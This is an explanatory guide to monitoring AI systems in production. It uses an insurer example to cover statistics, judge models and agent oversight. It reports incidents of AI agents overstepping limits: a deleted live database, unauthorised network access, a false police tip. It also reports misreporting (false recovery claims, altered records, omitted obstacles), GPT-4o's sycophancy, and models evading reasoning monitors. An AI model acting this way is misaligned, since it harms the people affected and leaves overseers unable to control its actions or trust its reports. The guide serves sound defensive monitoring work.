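Random human review is the most trustworthy substitute for ready answers, and the most expensive. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the insurer needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

reviewed cases. For a rate of about 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.000025, or about 3,000 cases. At 200 reviews a day, this takes 15 days. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases. The same precision for water-damage claims alone would take about eight months, because a random 200 claims include only 12 of them. The insurer can draw extra cases from a type it worries about, provided it weights them by their true share when it calculates the overall rate.

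Random samples often miss rare, serious errors. If handlers review 200 claims and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 claims a day.

Handlers also make mistakes. If 2% of decisions are wrong, and handlers catch 90% of these but also mark 1% of the correct decisions as wrong, they will report an error rate of 2.8%. The insurer can measure how often handlers make mistakes by giving some claims to two of them, who work separately and don't see the model's recommendation. For settling disagreements, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends structured discussion among specialists over a simple majority vote.

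### Fixed test cases on a schedule

The insurer already has 2,000 old claims with known outcomes and can run them through the live service every week. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends such runs periodically, not only after each known change, because customers of a hosted model usually cannot control its numerical precision. If reliability falls materially, the paper advises researchers to pause or go back.

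Using the same cases each time makes the test more sensitive, but only if the analyst compares them one by one. About 120 of the 2,000 claims concern water damage, and the burst-pipe fault would turn about 14 of these into wrong refusals. If the usual total is 80 errors, a rise to 94 is well within the variation between two separate samples. But if the model always gave the same answer to the same claim, the analyst would see 14 claims go from right to wrong and none go the other way, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 times. Language models are less consistent than that, and if 20 claims normally flip in each direction between runs, the analyst would see 34 go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. That difference is 1.9 standard deviations, which is not quite significant. Running every claim several times and taking the majority answer removes some of this noise.

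A fixed test set cannot reveal errors on kinds of claim it does not contain. Its answers also go out of date. After the court ruling on hidden pipes, for example, some of the refusals marked correct in the set would be wrong. And if engineers adjust the prompt until the system passes the test cases, good results on those cases are no longer good evidence of how well it handles new ones.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

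Some models attach to each answer a probability that it is correct. If these probabilities are accurate, the expected error rate is one minus their average. For example, with 7,000 claims at 99% and 3,000 at 90%, the insurer should expect 70 + 300 = 370 errors, or 3.7%. It would have this estimate the same day, without any review.

The method depends on calibration, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To check this, an analyst groups reviewed cases by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. The Brier score summarises the comparison in one number, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends both checks, and rescaling the probabilities if they are poorly calibrated.

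Calibration on old cases can fail just when the insurer needs it. A model without information about the court ruling will go on refusing hidden-pipe claims with the same confidence as before, and a model that has begun to classify burst pipes as floods may assign high confidence to those errors. Many bought-in language models don't supply usable probabilities. The insurer can ask such a model to state its confidence, but the reply is more generated text and needs the same checks.

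### Complaints and staff overrides

Complaints cost nothing to collect and can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But they are one-sided, because a customer whose claim the insurer overpays has no reason to complain. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy ones to reply. A change in the number of complaints about one type of claim is therefore more informative than the total.

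When a handler overturns a recommendation, the insurer gets a judgment from someone who has read the file, though overrides cover only the large claims. The MedJUDGE framework suggests a formal review of a medical judge model if staff override it more than 15% of the time, but offers this threshold only as an example. To tell whether a low override rate reflects a good model or tired handlers, the insurer can add known errors to the queue and withdraw them before any letter goes out. If handlers catch 60 out of 100 planted errors and overturn 3% of real recommendations, the real error rate is nearer 5% (3% divided by 0.6), assuming all the overturned recommendations were wrong.

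### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that grades another AI system's outputs. The insurer's judge would receive the claim, the policy, the recommendation and a written marking guide, then label the recommendation "right" or "wrong" and give a reason. It could grade the recommendations for all 10,000 claims every day.

Raw agreement with humans makes a judge look better than it is. Suppose 4% of the insurer's decisions are wrong. The judge flags 80% of the wrong ones (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the right ones (its specificity), so it agrees with the handlers on 94.4% of claims. A judge that never flagged anything would agree on 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

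κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is zero for the judge that never flags anything and 0.51 for the insurer's judge. A perfect judge would score 1.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this gap for 21 judge models from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 85% raw agreement. Judges did better on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 there, compared with 0.489 on MT-Bench. Good results on one task did not reliably carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The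 insurer therefore has to test a judge on its own claims.

Consistency does not prove accuracy either. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured one answer in a pair because of its position. The preference for longer answers, an older worry about judges, was nearly absent in these results, although Norman and colleagues used only one marking guide. Matters of taste remain difficult to judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers in only 68% of comparisons.

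*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes ways to find such weaknesses before relying on a judge. Testers alter a case so that the correct verdict changes, and check whether the judge's verdict changes too. They also alter only the layout, wording or length, which should not change the verdict. In the insurer's case, if testers move the date of the damage to the day after the policy expired, the judge should now mark a previously correct payment as an error. If they only rewrite the letter in bullet points, the judge should still mark the payment as correct.

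A judge may also share the faults of the model it grades. If both come from the same provider and classify burst pipes as floods, the judge will pass all 72 wrong refusals. A judge from a different provider makes this less likely, but two models can still make the same mistake.

### Correcting the judge's count

Flagged claims include correct decisions that the judge wrongly flagged, and leave out errors that it missed:

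observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the insurer's judge flags 8% of claims, the true error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. On a day with 10,000 claims, 400 decisions are wrong and the judge flags 320 of them. It also flags 480 of the 9,600 correct ones, so three in five flags are false. With this judge, the raw flag rate overstates true error rates below 20% and understates those above.

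The correction is very sensitive to the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.95, the same 8% flag rate would imply an error rate of 6.5%, and if it were 0.93, only 1.4%. The insurer can only estimate specificity from claims that handlers have checked, so the corrected rate needs a margin of error that includes this uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating one. In the paper's simulations, intervals based on the raw count almost never contained the true rate, while intervals calculated with this method contained it about 95% of the time.

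They also ask whether the judge is worth using, since the same human effort could go into a direct estimate. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, human review alone was more precise than the corrected count for all seven judges they tested. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected count was more precise even with the small model GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge helps most when about half the answers are wrong, which is far from the insurer's 4%.

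### Combining a few human reviews with many machine grades

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge differently. The estimate starts from the handlers' error rate and adjusts it according to whether their sample looks typical to the judge:

estimate = handlers' rate + λ × (judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate on the handlers' sample)

Suppose handlers find errors in 5% of a random sample of 200 claims. The judge flags 10% of the sample but 8% of the whole day's claims, so the sample probably contained a higher share of bad decisions than the day as a whole. With a weight λ of 0.39, the estimate falls to 5% − 0.39 × 2%, or 4.2%. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the handlers', and it is near zero for a useless judge.

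The table compares ways of using 200 human reviews when the judge grades all 10,000 claims and 4% of decisions are wrong.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Handlers' results alone | ±2.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction, with the judge's error rates estimated from the 200 | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered estimate, λ = 1 | ±3.2 |
| Prediction-powered estimate, λ = 0.39 | ±2.3 |
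| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims, weighted by their shares | ±1.8 |

The last method does best because handlers spend half their time where errors are common. They would find about 41 wrong decisions instead of 8, but only about one among the unflagged claims, so the insurer should pool several days of results before relying on that part of the estimate.

The gain from a prediction-powered estimate depends on ρ, the correlation between human and machine grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the equivalent number of human reviews as

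n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where n is the number of cases that humans review and N the number that the judge grades. For the insurer's judge ρ² is 0.29, so 200 reviews are worth about 281. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, reach a similar rule for comparing two systems: the share of human work saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and machine score differences. By either calculation, the insurer's judge would save less than a third of the reviewing. Arawjo advises against using a judge at all if ρ² is below 0.2, and recommends at least 0.4.

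Arawjo also warns against testing for a difference between two systems on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. In simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect". A judge with little random error and a slight preference for one system's style will consistently show a difference where none exists. For right-or-wrong grades, the risk fell as kappa rose, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings 37% of the time. Arawjo recommends correcting every such comparison with at least 30 human grades per system, on randomly chosen cases not used to tune the judge.

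Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan-Gladen correction because it remains valid when the true error rate changes. If errors have become more common since last month, a prediction-powered estimate based on last month's reviews is biased, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity may still be the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sensitivity and specificity can shift when the model under test changes. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a combined score (sensitivity + specificity − 1) of 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one such comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. An insurer that measured its judge on the old version of the claims model therefore cannot assume that the figures hold for the new one. Because handlers already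 review new claims every day, the prediction-powered estimate is the safer choice.

### When the judge drifts

If the judge suddenly flags more claims, either the claims model or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a set of anchor cases graded by humans. The monitoring software mixes one into the judge's work at regular intervals. Because the anchors and their grades never change, a shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge.

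Anchors cannot detect every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with humans over time because the cases have changed. A judge that handles ordinary letters well may do badly on letters written by chatbots, and old anchors would not include any. The insurer needs fresh human grades to detect this problem.

Netflix uses both live samples and a benchmark to check the AI judges that grade its short explanations of why it recommends a title. According to Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during its online experiments, and people graded about 300 of them. When the judge's agreement with the human grades fell past a threshold, the company retuned the judge's marking guide, subject to human approval.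 The benchmark began with about 900 examples, 54% of them bad. Kong and colleagues note that agreement on the benchmark does not estimate live quality, because bad explanations are much rarer in service. But a sample that matched live traffic would contain few failures. If 5% of explanations were bad, a weekly sample of 300 would include only about 15 bad ones, and the estimated share the judge catches would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

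Netflix's judges also screen explanations, sending rejected ones back for revision up to three times with reasons attached. This makes the pass rate a weak measure of quality. If a judge had a 20% chance of passing each bad draft, independently of the others, an explanation that was bad in all four versions would still have a 59% chance of passing. The sample that humans review therefore has to include explanations the judge has passed.

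### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI has not published the share of conversations affected, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

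The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Offline tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test before launch measured flattery specifically. OpenAI trusted the offline and A/B results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

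One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Its A/B tests also drew on these ratings, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well on them. The insurer would make the same mistake if it used customer satisfaction both to tune its model and to check it, since a model that paid every claim would score very well.

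Users noticed the problem quickly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model praising destructive ideas and delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began fully restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

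OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its launch process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. Deployers benefit most from the announcements, because they can then rerun their own tests when the model changes.

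### Anthropic's three faults, August and September 2025

The three infrastructure bugs behind the decline in Claude's answers in 2025 overlapped in time and had different symptoms. Anthropic gives these details in its post-mortem:

| Fault | Period | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Routing sent short requests to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
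| Misconfigured servers put stray characters in answers, such as Thai in a reply to an English question | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share unknown |
| A compiler bug could drop the most probable next word | From 25 or 26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, probable for some other requests; share unknown |

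A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the routing fault worse. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. Misrouting was rare for customers who reached the model through cloud hosts, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

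Benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all failed to reveal the problem, partly because a small fault is hard to distinguish from chance variation. If a model normally gets 900 out of 1,000 test questions right, chance alone gives that score a standard deviation of 9.5. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would reach eight of the questions, and failing all eight would lower the score by only about seven. At 16%, the effect would have been large enough to see, but only in tests routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

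User complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), says detailed user reports helped isolate the faults. The company built more sensitive tests, added a check for unexpected characters before each release, replaced the faulty word-selection method with an exact one, and began work on tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations.

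These measures did not prevent the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, which Anthropic again could not reproduce at first through staff use or tests. One of the three causes was a hidden instruction, added on 16 April, to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic investigated users' complaints with a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's hidden instructions and wants more of its staff to use the public version. The insurer's own prompts need the same care, since a limit on the length of refusal letters could remove the reasons that the rules require.

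## Monitoring AI agents that take actions

So far the insurer's model has only made recommendations, which other software or a handler carries out. Suppose the insurer now turns it into an agent, a model that works through a task in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. Each action is a tool call, a request in a fixed format that other software executes. The agent can look up a policy, edit a claim record, write to a customer, book a surveyor and pay up to 1,000 euros. It makes about 12 tool calls per claim, or 120,000 a day. Of these, 30,000 change a record, send a message or spend money, and the rest only read information.

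### Why averages are not enough

Suppose the 1,000-euro limit exists only in the agent's written instructions, and the agent pays a customer 90,000 euros instead of 900. The insurer makes 8,000 payments a day, including the large claims that handlers approve, with an average of 1,500 euros and a standard deviation of 4,000. The mistake raises the daily average by 11 euros, but chance alone moves it by about 45 (4,000 / √8,000). The error rate rises by one claim in 10,000, so neither chart would raise an alarm. Some harmful actions have no amount to chart and can't be undone, such as mailing one customer's medical report to another.

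Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If each of the 12 calls is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, 1.2% of claims, or about 120 a day, contain at least one wrong call. But errors may not be independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents using the same model tended to fail together. Suppose the agent mishandles 100 claims a day and a second agent checks its work. If the second agent misses 10% of the errors, 10 wrong claims remain, but if it uses the first agent's model and misses 60%, 60 remain.

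Pan and colleagues also cite a finding about agents that delegate to other agents. In some of these hierarchies, violations of authority increased with the number of levels, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. An insurer that tracked only completed claims would have seen an improvement and missed the violations.

### A record of every action

To investigate the 90,000-euro payment, the insurer needs to know what the agent tried to do, on whose authority, and what happened next. The table shows a record for an ordinary payment.

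| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Claim for a burst pipe, received at 9:02 | What did the customer want? |
| Model version | The provider's dated version name, with settings | Did the model change before the fault? |
| Instructions | Version 41 of the insurer's prompt, and the documents supplied with it | Did anyone forbid or allow the action? |
| Tool call | Pay 840 euros to the account on file | What exactly did the agent attempt? |
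| Permission used | Payments up to 1,000 euros, granted on 3 March | Who gave it this power? |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | Did the payment go through, and can staff reverse it? |
| Approver | Payment rule 7; above 1,000 euros, a handler's name | Which person or rule let it through? |

The insurer should also log the calls that its software refuses, since a blocked attempt may be the first sign of a fault. Sidhu and colleagues would add logs of changes in the agent's tasks and permissions, and organisational records such as documented safeguards and approval routes. Without these, an investigator in June could not tell what the agent was allowed to do in March.

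The software that executes the agent's calls should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. In simulated deployments, Anthropic saw agents alter records, hide a code change and mislabel a transcript. These simulations don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, but they are reason enough not to rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

One claim may leave records in the insurer's claims system, the provider's model service, a surveyor's booking site and a bank. Engineers link them by giving each task a number when it starts and passing that number with every call. Each call also carries its own number and the number of the call that led to it, so that an analyst can rebuild the sequence as a tree. Outside services often use their own numbers instead, so the insurer has to store both. It should also compare totals. If the log contains 7,912 payments for a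 day and the bank statement shows 7,915, the log is missing three payments.

Privacy limits how much the insurer can keep in its logs. Claim files contain medical reports and bank details, and a full log copies them into a second place. Replacing names with codes helps only partly, because the remaining details may still identify someone. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on such re-identification attacks, and add that some information, such as the text users supply to a model, may be hard for the deployer to monitor at all.

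Deleting the log's text after 30 days would protect customers, but staff may need it later. In two cases at Anthropic, staff discovered an agent's harmful action only after 72 days in one case and about seven months in the other. The insurer could keep the short action fields for several years and the full text for one year, in a separate store where staff must give a reason for every search.

### Checks before an action, soon after it and much later

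Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automated monitoring at providers: filters that screen inputs and outputs immediately, slower classifiers that examine what the filters flag, and periodic reviews of accumulated logs. A deployer can layer its checks on an agent in much the same way. The costs below are illustrative, for the insurer's 10,000 tasks and 30,000 consequential actions a day.

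| Check | Delay | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule before the action | Milliseconds | Almost nothing once an engineer has written it |
| Classifier before the action | About a second per action | If it wrongly stops 0.5% of actions, 150 false alarms, or 12.5 hours of handlers' time at five minutes each |
| Human approval before the action | Minutes to hours | 500 hours if a handler spends one minute on every action |
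| Judge model reads each finished task | Up to an hour | 200 euros at two cents a task, plus about 8 hours to check 100 flagged tasks |
| Handlers review a random 200 tasks | A day to several weeks | 33 hours at ten minutes each |

Fixed rules should come first because they take few resources to run and a persuasive letter cannot change them. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account. The restrictions have to be permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. For example, a limit in the payment software blocks the 90,000-euro payment whatever instructions the agent has received.

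A classifier can sometimes detect what a rule cannot, such as whether 840 euros is the right amount or whether a letter contains another customer's medical report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending a task is harmless in most tests, but at the insurer it could leave a claim marked as paid when no money has gone out. Someone therefore has to work through the interrupted tasks.

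Human approval works only if the insurer reserves it for a few kinds of action. If 300 actions a day involve a change of bank details or an unusually large payment, handlers can spend five minutes on each, which takes 25 hours of staff time a day. If all 30,000 daily actions needed approval, the insurer would need more than 60 full-time staff at one minute per action, and they would probably soon be approving actions without reading them.

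Reviewing an action after it has been taken can prevent harm only while staff can still undo the action. The insurer can lengthen that period by holding payments for two hours and letters until the evening. Most customers won't notice the delay, and it gives a judge model time to read the whole task, including steps that looked harmless on their own.

If one task a day goes badly wrong, a random daily sample of 200 out of 10,000 tasks has a 2% chance of including it, so handlers would wait 50 days on average to see such a failure. They would do better to look at every case of a rare and dangerous kind, such as changed bank details, and use the random sample to look for problems nobody has anticipated.

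Searching old logs can also fail when staff leave out relevant logs. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth case from January.

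The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken a person more than 400 working years. The wider search is better evidence than the first because it looked for traces of internet access instead of relying on a list of tests thought to have that access. But it depended on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

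### Measures suited to agents

| Measure | How the insurer counts it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the permitted scope | Attempts per 10,000 tool calls, and the share of tasks with at least one | The count falls if someone widens the permissions |
| Reversals | Share of payments, edits and letters that staff later cancel or correct | Recent weeks look better because corrections take time |
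| Repeated attempts after a refusal | Further calls that seek a result which a rule or person has already refused | Retrying after a network fault is normal |
| Unreported obstacles | Share of tasks with an unresolved error in the log that the agent's report leaves out | An agent that reports every trivial error scores well, but staff stop reading |
| Human overrides | Share of actions sent for approval that handlers refuse or change | Tired handlers refuse less |
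| Spending per task | Payments, fees and computing costs, including the highest value each day | The average hides a single runaway task |

Pan and colleagues recommend recording exposure, for example in tool calls or hours of work, because a rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents alone. The rate also depends on which unit is used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. If each run had contained 200 tool calls and each of the nine had included one bad call, the rate per call would have been only 0.1%. The insurer should report the rates per run and per call. With only 43 runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. It is also weak evidence about claims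 work, because the task was to break into a simulated network and the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

Rates from ordinary use are much lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of a Claude system card, reports that Anthropic's offline monitoring found models getting round restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single model outputs) and transferring data without authorisation in under 0.0002%. At those rates, the insurer's 120,000 completions a day would include fewer than 12 cases of getting round restrictions a day and fewer than one unauthorised data transfer every four days. The figures cover only what the monitoring caught.

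Repeated attempts deserve attention even when each later call is permitted. If the payment software refuses a payment of 1,400 euros and the agent then pays 700 euros twice, each payment is within the limit, but the total exceeds it. The limit should therefore apply to the whole claim, and the log should link each refusal to the calls that follow it.

An agent can also fail to mention a problem. Suppose an insurer's agent can't open a surveyor's report, but pays the claim anyway and writes "documents reviewed". The insurer can detect this by comparing errors in the tool log with the agent's final report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions, so a deployer may be able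 to reduce them without waiting for a new model.

Spending needs a hard limit as well as a chart. An agent that retries a failed call every two seconds all weekend makes 86,400 calls. At one cent each, that costs 864 euros but adds only about four cents to the average cost per claim across 20,000 claims. A limit of 50 calls per task would stop the agent in under two minutes.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

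Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts unintended actions by Claude models into four groups: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data protected by a token or fee, and getting round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

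In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

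A list of prohibited actions covers only the ones its writer thought of. If the test software had allowed submissions only on approved sites, it would have stopped this submission without judging its content. The insurer's agent should likewise have a list of the forms it may submit, and any other submission should be blocked.

The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. This was a near miss by the insurer's definitions, but the safeguard that worked belonged to the police. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), though Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of the delay was in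 detection, and the police could not have shortened it because they had no reason to look for a machine-written tip in their spam.

Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case, in which the model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. The Philadelphia tip fits this explanation less well. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, and says its view may change with further analysis.

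The company shut down the automated process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It has taken some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, has begun moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure, and is changing its training. When staff tested its new blocking tools on the cases in the report, the tools stopped every one. This check is necessary but weak, because the developers already knew those cases. A better test would use new cases written by people who haven't seen the tools.

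Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That judgement depends on how good its search was, and METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

### The deleted database at SaaStr

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. He described the episode on X as it happened and posted screenshots.

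Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and said it was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Neither company published a full log, so the cause is uncertain. The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which news reports emphasised, is generated text and not evidence of why the command ran.

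Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, but the agent still had permission to delete live data. Removing that permission would have prevented the loss however the agent interpreted the instruction. The agent's false statement about recovery could have caused more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and rebuilt the records by hand. To find out whether an action can be undone, an organisation should therefore ask an engineer or check the backup system rather than rely on the agent that took the action.

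### Monitors that read reasoning or internal activity

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this text may find a plan to ignore a limit before the agent carries it out. But the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and Pan and colleagues note that this can happen even when the model's answer is correct.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning has become less dependable with recent models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November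 2026), quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that this model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model also showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, so good test results are less reliable evidence that a monitor will work in deployment.

A deployer may not notice when such a monitor gets worse. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 10,000 tasks a day involve serious misconduct, and the monitor catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks. It raises 107 alerts a day. If a new model version cuts the share it catches to 40%, missed cases double from three to six a day, but alerts fall only to 104. The insurer can measure the decline only by testing the monitor on cases with known answers, and these must include reasoning from the new version.

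Lindsey's team is working on "white-box" monitors, which examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but translating parts of its internal activity into readable text is easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

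The insurer cannot run white-box monitors on a model it reaches only through the provider's service, and some providers show customers at most a summary of the chain of thought. The insurer can ask the provider which monitors it runs, what share of known bad cases they catch and whether anyone has repeated the test on the current version. If a monitor detects a plan to exceed a payment limit, the insurer should hold the payment and investigate. If the monitor detects nothing, the payment must still pass the usual limits and reviews.

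## Deciding when an alert must be escalated

One complaint in the NIST workshops was that staff may not know what to do after they detect an anomaly. Rao and colleagues do not say how many organisations have this problem. Better detection would not solve it, so an organisation has to decide beforehand who checks an alert, how quickly, and who hears about it next.

### From arrival to decision

Suppose the insurer's software raises an alert at six o'clock on the Monday evening of the burst-pipe fault. The model has refused 120 of the day's 600 water-damage claims, when it would normally refuse 48 and the three-sigma limit is 68. The software opens a record and starts a clock. The clock has to start at the alert so that the record includes any delay in confirming the fault.

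The monitoring analyst first checks that the count is right, since a batch of duplicate records could produce the same jump. The analyst then reads a random 20 of the 120 refused claims, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes each, and finds that 12 of the refusals are wrong. With a sample this small, the true share could be from 36% to 81%, or 43 to 97 households. The insurer would make the same decision at either end of that range, so reading more claims would waste time.

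The analyst then rates the severity of the fault, based on how many people it affects, how much it harms each of them, whether it is still going on and whether staff can undo its effects. The insurer can reverse a wrong refusal, but a family without heating may already have borrowed money for a plumber. If the analyst is unsure between two ratings, the higher one is safer, because staff can easily lower it an hour later.

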